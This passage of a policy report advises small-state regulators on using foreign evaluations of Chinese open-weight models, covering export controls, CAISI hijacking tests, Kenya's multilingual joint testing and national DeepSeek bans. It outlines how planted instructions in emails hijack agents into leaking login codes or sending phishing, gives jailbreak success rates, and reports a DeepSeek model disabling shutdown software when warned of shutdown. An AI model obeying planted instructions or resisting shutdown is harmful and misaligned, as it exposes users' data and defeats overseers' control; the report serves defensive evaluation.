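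The US government instead restricted access to computing power. In mid-November, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) announced a rule restricting the supply of advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now also need licences to send certain advanced computing products to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

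Exame relays a report, which Moonshot has not confirmed, that the company cancelled a $150 million contract for chips in an Indonesian data centre. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes an unnamed person who estimated that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, could be delayed until about mid-2027. If that happens, defenders everywhere would get more time, but countries that want cheap open models would also wait longer. The US chip curbs have no effect on copies of K3.

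Beijing had sent mixed signals. In early July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). Days later, President Xi Jinping gave a speech calling for openness, but also for security and control. In August, Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance these aims.

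On 16 October two Chinese ministries published a draft that would require export licences for the weights and other core technology of the largest models. It covers models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, have at least two trillion weights, or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, and only four, including K3, had reached the size threshold. The ranking criterion is vague enough to cover popular models that are much smaller.

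The draft would still leave considerable room for open releases. It excludes technology that is already public, so it would not apply to K3's published weights. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says open-source releases will receive automatic licences. But the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), cautions that such exceptions do not apply until the government issues final rules. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register certain exports, including the licensing of model weights abroad. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the exact scope of this requirement remains unsettled.

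Consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the measures as a proposal on 3 December. By then, developers had begun to adjust: Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release, as Ding and Anderson report. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it could cut off the supply but is not doing so. A health ministry that plans to build on the next large Qwen model should take the possibility of a cutoff seriously, although it can keep using the weights it already has.

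### What a small state can influence

Country D cannot decide whether Moonshot publishes K4 or delete K3 from a server abroad, but it has some power over hosts that want its business. The regulator could require any host with public contracts or servers in the country to name the exact model it runs, know who its customers are, keep logs for a fixed period and close accounts used for attacks. The new American rule helps a little because it pushes data centres with advanced chips to check who owns their customers, and a local regulator could ask for the same records. A determined criminal would choose a host elsewhere, but would lose the convenience of a server close to the target.

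Only defences work against every attacker, whichever model they use and wherever they are. ExploitBench tests models on known vulnerabilities, which updates usually fix. If a ministry updates its browsers every three months, a fix waits about 45 days on average to be installed. Weekly updates cut the wait to three or four days, and most browsers can update automatically. On the internal network, technicians can add the defences that the range lacked by turning on alerts, assigning someone to read them, and separating the patient database from office computers. These measures don't require a licence from Beijing or a graphics card.

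The state can also guard against losing access to the open models it uses by storing copies on the national mirror. K3 alone, at 1.4 terabytes, would nearly double the mirror's size, but a second disk costs little. The ministries could then change hosts, or keep using the models they have during a dispute between Washington and Beijing, though they would gradually fall behind attackers who get newer ones.

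## What other states can learn from American tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

Country D could not have tested Kimi K3 itself, but it could read the British and American results free of charge a week after the model came out. CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), publishes its other tests of Chinese models in the same way. A small regulator can use these reports without asking permission, but it has to work out which results apply to the systems in its own country and how far to trust an American agency that rates the rivals of American companies.

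### From DeepSeek R1 to GLM-5.2

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the comparison covered 19 benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks, including some public ones and others that CAISI built with universities and federal agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's online service. The security results therefore describe the models, and they don't show a regulator what DeepSeek does with the questions people type into its app.

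Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away login credentials. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar results.

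In May 2026 CAISI published a report on a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with results on ability and cost but none on hijacking or harmful requests. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old, although DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with American models only two months old. V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, the opposite of the earlier result on cost.

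CAISI tested security again in July 2026, this time on GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face's investigators used. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked it. CAISI then had an automated system write new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for more rounds than the other open-weight models in the test, but for fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one harmful task and one way of delivering it, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

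GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to turn a software flaw into a working attack, presumably because the wording didn't sound criminal. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

The difference between the two reports' results is not a reliable measure of progress, because GLM-5.2 comes from a different company than R1-0528 and CAISI compared it with newer American models. The GLM-5.2 report is better evidence for the narrower claim that a Chinese open-weight model need not be easy to hijack. A ministry that wants an open-weight model therefore has a reason to compare several before choosing one.

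### One hijacking test from start to finish

CAISI's early hijacking tests used AgentDojo, a free framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes. For GLM-5.2 it used a private test of its own called HijackEval, which works on the same principle:

1. The testers fill a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and give the agent tools for working with them.
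2. They write a harmless task for the user, such as summarising the day's meetings, and a harmful one for the attacker, such as sending a login code to a stranger.
3. They hide the attacker's task in an email, a calendar entry or a document that the agent will read while doing the user's task.
4. They try different wordings of the hidden text on practice scenarios and keep the one that works best against this particular model.
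5. They run that wording on fresh scenarios and check what the agent does. If it sends the code to the stranger, the attack has succeeded.
6. They divide the number of successful attacks by the number of scenarios to get the attack success rate.

The result depends heavily on the fourth step. In tests CAISI published in January 2025, the best existing attack worked against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of scenarios. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best one worked in 81%. They developed the new attacks in a simulated office, but the attacks also succeeded in simulations of a bank, a travel service and a workplace chat. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about the target system.

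None of the public attacks tested on GLM-5.2 succeeded, but this result deserves some caution because an attacker with time and money would write new ones, as CAISI's automated system did. Zero successes also don't rule out a small failure rate, and neither did ProjectDiscovery's perfect scores.

CAISI also found that repeated attempts made attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet more successful. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost always be enough, so the agent must have consistently resisted some of the tasks. A regulator should ask for the result on each task, since the average would count sending a harmless email to a stranger the same as copying a whole database.

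### How to read "12 times more likely"

If one model follows planted instructions 12 times as often as another, the rates could be 6% and 0.5%, or 60% and 5%. An office might accept a model with a 6% rate for some purposes, with precautions, but would have trouble finding a safe use for an agent with a 60% rate.

Press accounts of the 2025 study give some of the underlying rates. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models, or about nine times as often. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model in none, so no ratio can be calculated. These figures indicate the scale of the problem but don't exactly explain the factor of 12, which is for a different model, R1-0528.

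Even the lower rate, 4%, may be too high. Suppose 20 attackers each send an office one hostile letter, and each letter has an independent 4% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 56% (1 − 0.96²⁰). At 37% per letter, it is over 99.9%. The office would be safer using the model with the 4% rate, but it would be imprudent to let either model send out confidential records unsupervised.

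No model on the market seems immune to hijacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, though some models were hijacked far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the more secure models tended to work on the less secure ones too, but the reverse was not true. A small testing team could therefore start with attacks that have already worked on a more secure model.

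### Whether the results carry over

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) published its assessment on 17 July. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 exactly four weeks later. A ministry that rented the newest version from a host could no longer rely on the assessment. A newer version can also be less secure. CAISI found DeepSeek's V3.1 less secure than the older R1-0528, even though V3.1 was more capable.

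Compression is a smaller concern for CAISI's results than for a typical ministry's, since many ministries will run copies at four bits per weight. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at eight bits instead of 16 because Z.ai itself seemed to serve that version. To check whether compression had affected the model, CAISI repeated two of the developer's tests, one on science questions and one on mathematics, and got matching scores. This is reasonable evidence that the model kept its general ability, but weaker evidence about refusals or resistance to hijacking, which CAISI did not compare across the two precisions.

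Fine-tuning creates more uncertainty, and CAISI did not test models with their built-in safeguards removed. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second congressional committee wrote that products built on such a model inherit its training and behaviour. For weaknesses, this is a sensible starting assumption, since a firm that trains a model on tax letters has no particular reason to make it harder to hijack. The assumption is poor for strengths such as refusals, which fine-tuning eroded in the labour ministry's chatbot.

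Other CAISI work shows that a model's answers can depend heavily on the language of the question. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, on politically sensitive questions, its answers in Chinese matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and a minimal share in Spanish and Arabic. Political answers are different from hijacking, and a model might resist planted instructions equally well in all four languages. But a regulator cannot assume this, especially for a language with little text in the training data.

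The software around a model can change its behaviour just as much. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports on October 2026 tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. That fell to 2% when its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Two ministries using identical weights could therefore get very different results if only one integrator included that instruction.

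Filters also complicate CAISI's comparison between countries. In its security and safeguard tests, CAISI left the American companies' filters on, as they are for the public, but ran the Chinese models without added filters, as a self-hosting user might. That is a reasonable comparison for a ministry choosing between an American online service and an unprotected model on its own server. If the ministry would add filters, the comparison probably makes the Chinese models look worse than they would be in use. CAISI also warns that tests through the developers' own services might give different results.

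Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage from hijacking, just as it limits the damage from a backdoor. The agents in CAISI's tests could send messages and run programs, so their failures show what might happen to an office that gives agents the same permissions.

### A tax office with a compressed DeepSeek model

Suppose the tax office in country D has an assistant built on R1-0528. A local firm fine-tuned the model on 40,000 old letters in the national language and compressed it to four bits per weight. The assistant runs on the office's own server, reads taxpayers' letters, looks up their accounts and emails the replies. CAISI never tested this version, but several of its findings still help:

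| CAISI's finding | Use to the tax office |
|---|---|
| R1-0528 follows planted instructions far more often than American frontier models | High. The office should assume that its version does too, though the exact rate is unknown |
| R1-0528 answers 94% of malicious requests after a common jailbreak | Moderate. The office should not count on refusals, which matters most if the public can use the assistant directly |
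| DeepSeek's models repeat more of the Party's misleading claims than American ones | Low for letters about tax |
| DeepSeek's models trail in programming and hacking tasks | Very low, since the assistant does neither |
| An American model cost 35% less for similar results | None. The office runs its own server, and prices have changed since 2025 |
| GLM-5.2 resists hijacking better than other open-weight models | Useful when the office next chooses a model, but no evidence about the present one |

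The first finding is serious enough to justify a local test. A technician writes 100 fictional letters in the national language and hides in each an instruction to send an account statement to an outside address. She runs the letters through the original R1-0528 and the office's version, giving both the same tools and standing instructions. Suppose the attack succeeds 30 times against the original and 41 times against the office's version.

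Fine-tuning or compression may have made the model worse, but chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. The office has little reason to run the several hundred more letters needed to find out, because both rates are far too high for an assistant that can email taxpayers' records. It would do better to stop the assistant from sending email, have a clerk send each reply, and limit the assistant to the account of the taxpayer whose letter it is reading. It can then repeat the test to see whether any planted instruction still gets data out.

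Foreign tests are most useful to the office when they reveal a weakness. One bad result was enough to prompt an inexpensive local check and a change in permissions. If CAISI had found R1-0528 almost impossible to hijack, the office would still have needed the local test before relying on that finding, because any of the changes made in country D could have removed the model's resistance.

### The evaluator's interest

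CAISI does not claim to be neutral between countries. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre's new name. The change follows a presidential order, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), that federal agencies call AI "Super Intelligence". The centre's duties include assessing the systems of "adversary" countries and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This is awkward for a regulator in country D, because the agency whose tests it borrows may one day lobby against its rules.

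American politicians have used the results to argue against relying on foreign AI. When the 2025 study came out, Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said it showed why such reliance is "dangerous and shortsighted". In country D, foreign AI includes American models. The House Homeland Security Committee cited a later NIST finding about Z.ai's newest model in a report that recommends building an American alternative.

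The harshest critic of the 2025 study was Eric Hartford, who has a stake in the debate because he makes AI models that don't refuse requests. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he calls the study a political hit piece. He objects that outsiders cannot reproduce the private benchmarks, that CAISI left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, and that CAISI blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app and its downloadable weights. He also points out that the study contains no evidence of a backdoor.

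Hartford's point about the app is sound, but he goes too far in concluding that local weights pose no security threat. A hijacked assistant on a local server can still email a taxpayer's records to a thief if it has the tools. His complaint about open models is only partly right, since gpt-oss was among the four American models. The complaint is stronger against the factor of 12, which compares DeepSeek with "frontier" models, a group that may not include gpt-oss. Hartford attributes DeepSeek's weakness to lower spending on safety training. He may be right, but the tax office has to deal with the weakness whatever its cause.

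The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* also suggests a political agenda, but its more specific reason for doubt is that two measures of the gap between American and Chinese models disagree. The gap appears to be widening in CAISI's report on V4 Pro, while an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant. The two use different tests, so both could be correct. A regulator should be wary of judging a whole country's progress by a single trend line.

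CAISI has also published results that do not help promote American models. It found V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American rival on most tests and GLM-5.2 hard to hijack, and it had earlier shown an American model failing 81% of the time. It chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance, which makes it harder to pick flattering ones afterwards. This does not prove that CAISI is impartial, but it makes it unlikely that CAISI invented results outright.

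Other evaluators support some of CAISI's findings. Fortune (2025) reports that months before CAISI's study, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 jailbreak prompts on R1, and it blocked none. UK AISI agreed with CAISI that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6 on short tasks. Fangcun, whose core members come from a Chinese university, found faults in a Chinese model without funding or special access from DeepSeek. However, it did not repeat CAISI's hijacking test, and it warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

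Repeating a test can expose mistakes, unusual settings and luck. Even CAISI's own results vary slightly. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July assessment and 24% in the comparison that UK AISI and CAISI published six days later with the Kimi K3 results. A gap of two or three points between models should therefore not decide a purchase. A repeat test is less reassuring when the second team shares methods with the first, and UK AISI has helped CAISI write attacks.

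Published methods also help. CAISI has released its improved version of AgentDojo, so anyone can rerun or translate that test. HijackEval remains private, which makes sense because developers could train their models on a public test and score well without making them safer. But outsiders then have to take CAISI's word for the scenarios and the scoring.

Neither remedy changes which models are tested. The White House's AI plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and these reports include American models mainly for comparison. A ministry that uses an American assistant will therefore learn less from them about that assistant's weaknesses. The regulator would have to look for tests by someone else, or start with the competition in which all 13 models failed.

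### A procedure for a regulator without a laboratory

A regulator can use such a report without any formal agreement with the agency that wrote it:

1. Ask the deployer for the exact base model, its version, and every later change. If nobody can name the base model, the report is of no use for this system.
2. Read the section on methods before the summary. Note whether the testers ran the weights or an online service, at what precision, in which languages, and with which filters and tools.
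3. Replace each ratio with the two rates behind it. If the report gives only a ratio, treat it as a warning and not as a measurement.
4. Keep the weaknesses that could affect this system's task. Set aside any strength that a local change might have undone.
5. Look for a second evaluator with a different sponsor. If the two disagree, check whether they tested the same version in the same way.
6. Have a technician run about 100 planted instructions in the local language against the real system, or a copy with invented data. CAISI's version of AgentDojo is a free starting point.
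7. Set permissions on the assumption that some attacks will succeed, and write down which changes to the system will require a new test.

The first five steps might take an official two or three days, and most of that reading applies to every system built on the same model. If the local test and the review of permissions take one person-week per system, the regulator in country D could cover 20 systems that share a base model in under 21 person-weeks. Full audits of the same 20 systems would take 120 person-weeks. But the shorter check would miss a hidden backdoor.

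## Kenya's part in joint tests by national AI institutes

To test an assistant in a local language, a regulator needs people who can write hostile messages in that language and judge how the assistant handles them. Kenya has contributed this kind of work to tests run by a group of national AI institutes, of which it is the only African member. The group first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI lists the other members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* quotes Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, who hoped the network would help countries share knowledge and avoid fragmented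 rules.

The network has published three joint tests. The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led the first, a pilot in November 2024. It included results in Swahili, but Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no record of an African role in analysing them. Kenya took part in the second and third tests, in February and July 2025. Adan and colleagues found no later joint test.

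### Safeguards in ten languages

In the second test, the institutes checked whether models' safeguards hold outside English. They gave prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili (Swahili), to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and the version of Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

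The institutes translated the prompts or corrected machine translations. Singapore then ran the tests in all the languages on its own software, Moonshot, and had a third model judge the answers. Native speakers at each institute checked those judgments. Kenya's staff checked the Kiswahili ones and wrote the analysis.

Across all languages, the reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a category, and at least one of them gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. Kenya's reviewers also saw answers that switched into English, repeated the question, or gave part of a harmful instruction before calling it illegal. The judging model also made mistakes, such as failing to classify a reply that began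 "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal.

Vij and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from a single run per language, that most languages had few reviewers, and that translated prompts sometimes kept names and references that made little sense locally. Japan's team added that reviewers could see the judging model's verdict before giving their own, which may have inflated agreement between the two.

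### Fraud and data leaks by AI agents

The third test covered AI agents in nine languages. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the part on cybersecurity. For the first part, Singapore gave 156 tasks per language to a large closed model and a smaller open-weight one, both unnamed in the report. Most tasks came from public datasets, but Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, some on phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools for them. Kenyan staff also translated tasks and reviewed the results in Kiswahili.

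An agent passed if it refused a harmful request, or did a harmless one without causing harm or stopped to ask for missing details. Kenya's reviewers reached these results:

| Task in Kiswahili | Passes by the large closed model | Passes by the smaller open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful request (93 tasks) | 31 | 12 |
| Harmless request, with a hostile instruction planted in the material (38) | 30 | 12 |
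| Harmless request that is vague or easy to handle unsafely (25) | 18 | 7 |
| All 156 tasks | 79 (51%) | 31 (20%) |

Some failures were harmless, because an agent also failed if it refused a legitimate request or could not use its tools. But the better model at least partly helped with two thirds of the openly harmful requests. Overall, the two models together had a pass rate of about 40% in English, only slightly better than the 35% in Kiswahili.

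The detailed results are less reliable. In 13 of the fraud tasks, the testers planted a hostile instruction. Kenya's reviewers passed the closed model on all 13 in Kiswahili, while Japan's reviewers passed each model on at most four in English. The closed model may have behaved differently in the two languages, but the two teams may also have applied the rules differently. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers sometimes disagreed about the same behaviour. The testers also ran each combination of model and language only once.

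Two other models acted as judges and disagreed with Kenya's reviewers on 38% and 42% of the Kiswahili tasks. Their verdicts were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and they tended to be more lenient than people. In the second test, which used chat answers, the judge disagreed with reviewers on no more than about 5% of Kiswahili answers. Agents are harder to judge, but the organisers had also since moved the judges' verdicts off the reviewers' main worksheet, so some of the earlier agreement may have come from reviewers seeing the verdicts. A regulator that saved money by letting a model mark a Kiswahili agent test would get many wrong marks, most of them probably too generous.

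### What Kenya gained

Kenya's staff gained practice in designing and reviewing tests and were credited as co-authors of both reports. Their influence grew from the second test, in which they reviewed answers to other people's prompts, to the third, in which they added tasks about frauds they considered important. But Kenya's ten tasks were only about 6% of the total, and Singapore supplied the scoring guide and led the analysis.

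Adan and colleagues coded the role of every member in all three tests. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no record of running a model in any of them. In the third test, France and South Korea ran variations of their own, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Canada is a wealthy country, so a lack of money cannot fully explain the pattern. The records do not show whether either country wanted to run models, and the reports may omit some of the two countries' work.

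Adan and colleagues call the result a "control gap", in which some members supply languages and tasks while others control the computers and the scoring. They sensibly propose that each participant lead work on one category of harm, get direct access to the models for several years, and be free to publish separately and reuse the material. Their broader finding, that evaluators are independent only when they control their own infrastructure, is weaker than it sounds because, as they acknowledge, their definition of independence already includes being able to run and repeat tests.

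For small open-weight models, Kenya could probably close much of this gap now. The prompts and scoring measures from the second test are public. Gemma 2 takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it fits on one rented graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. A good laptop is enough for a rough test. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes running 100 harmful requests in English, Swahili and four other languages on an 8-billion-weight Llama model in about two hours on one consumer computer. Another small model marked the answers. Marking is the step most likely to go wrong in Swahili, and Kenya's institute already has people trained to do it.

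The published results are of little use for choosing a product. The second report names its two models but does not show which scores belong to which, and the third names none. A Kenyan bank cannot learn from either report which model to avoid, whereas CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 name the models tested. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, warn that someone who hears that a national institute has tested agents in Kiswahili may assume that safety in Kiswahili is settled. The tasks on fraud and leaks did not cover jailbreaks or harmful chat answers.

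Taking part in the joint tests did not give Kenya's institute any power to examine AI systems in Kenyan banks or hospitals. Only Kenyan law can grant that power, and in February 2026 the country had no dedicated AI law and relied on its Data Protection Act of 2019, according to the International Science Council (2026). The institute's staff may be able to recognise a hijacked agent working in Kiswahili, but they still need someone with legal authority to give them access to it.

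### How medicines regulators share reviews

Small medicines regulators also face more products than they can examine, and they have shared the work for years. The World Health Organization (WHO) encourages them to practise reliance, in which a regulator gives significant weight to another authority's assessment but makes its own decision and remains responsible for it. Recognition goes further, because the regulator accepts the other authority's decision as its own. WHO expects a regulator that relies on others to be open about doing so, to act within its own law, and to have enough expertise to judge whether the assessment fits local conditions. The regulator must also confirm that the product on its market is essentially the one the other authority assessed.

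In southern Africa, regulators assess medicines together through a scheme named ZaZiBoNa after its founders, Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia. They started it in October 2013 with WHO support. *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency* describes the problems that led to it: long backlogs, staff who left, and too little expertise for some kinds of medicine. All 16 countries of the Southern African Development Community now belong, though according to one study only nine were active.

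A manufacturer agrees to a joint review and submits its dossier, the file of evidence on the product, to the participating countries. The regulators assess the dossier, send the manufacturer questions and make a recommendation. Each country then decides for itself whether to register the medicine, because ZaZiBoNa has no legal authority of its own.

By December 2021 the scheme had assessed 333 applications, about 40 a year, with a median of 12 months to a recommendation. *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency* calls this much shorter than the times some members report for their national procedures. The scheme probably does save time, but how much is uncertain. The 12 months do not include the time a country then takes to register the medicine, and patients cannot get it until that is done. Manufacturers also have to consent, so the medicines in the scheme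 may be better documented than the rest.

The scheme loses some of the time it saves because countries have kept their own procedures. *Evaluation of the Good Review Practices* reports that countries sent questions about the same product at different times, which delayed registration and denied manufacturers the benefit of entering several markets at once. Regulators who shared AI audits would need to agree on one list of questions and one timetable.

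### Where the comparison holds

A medicine has a fixed composition and an applicant who wants approval. Some AI products come close to this, but a model that someone has downloaded and altered usually does not:

| | Medicine in a joint review | Altered model from a hub | Named commercial system in a fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks for approval? | The manufacturer | Often nobody | The supplier |
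| Who provides the evidence? | The manufacturer, in its dossier | The uploader, if anyone | The supplier, if the contract or law requires it |
| Is it the same product in each country? | Yes, if made to the same specification | Only if the files and the software around them match | The core is, but settings and databases may differ |
| What happens when it changes? | The manufacturer must apply again for important changes | The uploader may tell nobody | The supplier can have a duty to report it |
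| Do results carry over between countries? | Usually | Less well between languages | Less well between languages |

A country can test a model that anyone can download even when no company has applied for approval, as Singapore did with Mistral Large and Gemma 2. But without an applicant, nobody has to supply the training records, answer questions or report a change. A medicines regulator can insist on all of these because a company that refuses cannot legally sell its product.

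A shared review would therefore suit products such as a hospital's X-ray software, a bank's fraud detector or a benefits assistant that one company sells to several governments. The supplier would have to identify every version and keep it unchanged between approvals. The owner of a closed online service could also apply for review, but regulators could rely on the result only if the owner kept an approved version available and told them before replacing it. If a model has been altered, countries could still share tests of the base model and the hashes of common files.

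Language is the largest difference from medicine. A tablet that works in Lusaka will normally work in Windhoek, but a safeguard that holds in English may fail in Kiswahili. A South African test in English might miss a weakness that appears only in Kiswahili, so countries could divide the work by language. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda use Kiswahili as a national and official language, and many people speak it in Rwanda, Burundi and parts of the Democratic Republic of Congo. One good Kiswahili test could help all six countries.

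### What a regional pool could save

Suppose country D and four neighbours all use the same 20 commercial systems, each in a fixed version. At six person-weeks per audit, country D would need 120 person-weeks to audit them all alone. If the five countries divided the full audits equally, and each spent one more person-week per system on its own language, settings and permissions, country D's share would fall to 44 person-weeks (20 × (6/5 + 1)). The 76 person-weeks saved would be enough for 12 more audits of systems that only country D uses. Meetings would use some of that time, and the saving would shrink quickly if the supplier sold each country a different configuration.

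A pool like this needs staff and computers that outlast a single project. Adan and colleagues examined 12 African projects that evaluated AI between 2022 and 2025, and all ran on temporary resources such as grants or free credits from cloud companies. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate for several years, but Adan and colleagues found no public record that it has its own computers for testing. An essay from the Washington think tank Brookings proposes that African researchers form networks to share computing power and that the African Union support joint safety research.

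Two programmes announced in 2026 have UN support, but their stated aims are broader than testing. In February, UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) reported that 130 African innovators would get computing power to develop and deploy AI for climate, food security and local-language voice services. In July, the UN-supported Artificial Intelligence Capacity Development Network opened in Geneva, and a Kenyan university, JKUAT, was among its founding members (JKUAT, 2026). Either programme could help train future testers. A shared Kiswahili test would also need people to mark the results every year. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each of 156 tasks, one model takes 26 hours. A team of two could therefore test a new model every week and still have time to write up its findings.

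## National bans on DeepSeek

In early 2025 several governments restricted DeepSeek within days of its app becoming popular, whereas joint tests take years to organise. Italy's data protection authority did so without examining the model. People call all these measures bans, but they differ considerably. Italy restricted the service for the general public, Taiwan and Australia restricted its use by their own public bodies, and South Korea persuaded the company to suspend new downloads while it corrected its faults.

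### What each government did

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind DeepSeek which personal data they collected, why, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, had removed the app from Italian app stores, and were not subject to EU data protection law. Officials confirmed the removal but found that people who had already registered could still use the website. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) then imposed an immediate "definitive limitation" on processing the data of people in Italy, which amounts to a ban on the service.

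South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) questioned DeepSeek on 31 January. *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, reports that investigators detected the app silently contacting servers of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. DeepSeek admitted it had neglected Korean law and stopped new downloads on 15 February, though existing users kept access. Over the next ten weeks it added an age check, a Korean privacy policy and a way for users to keep their questions out of training. It also stopped sending users' questions to a ByteDance affiliate. Downloads resumed on 28 April, although The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that the company had accepted the regulator's recommendations only in part.

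Taiwan's digital ministry acted against DeepSeek on 31 January, saying that it is a Chinese product and that it sends data across borders, where information may leak (Taipei Times, 2025). The ministry needed no new law because it relied on cabinet principles from 2019, but it gave no details of enforcement.

In Australia, the head of the Department of Home Affairs issued a binding direction on 4 February. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* quotes her concern about DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data" and reports her concern that the data could be exposed to orders from outside the courts. Officials can apply for an exemption for legitimate business, according to MLex's *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices, amid security concerns* (2025).

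India is the best-documented case among poorer countries. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) describes a finance ministry circular of 29 January that told staff to avoid AI tools, naming ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on office devices because the tools endangered confidential documents. Within days, India's technology minister said that DeepSeek's open model could run on Indian servers after security checks.

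| Country | Legal basis | What the measure covered | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Data of people in Italy, through DeepSeek's app, website and other services | In force in January 2026 |
| South Korea | Personal Information Protection Act | New downloads of the public app | Suspension over after ten weeks; case closed in November 2025 |
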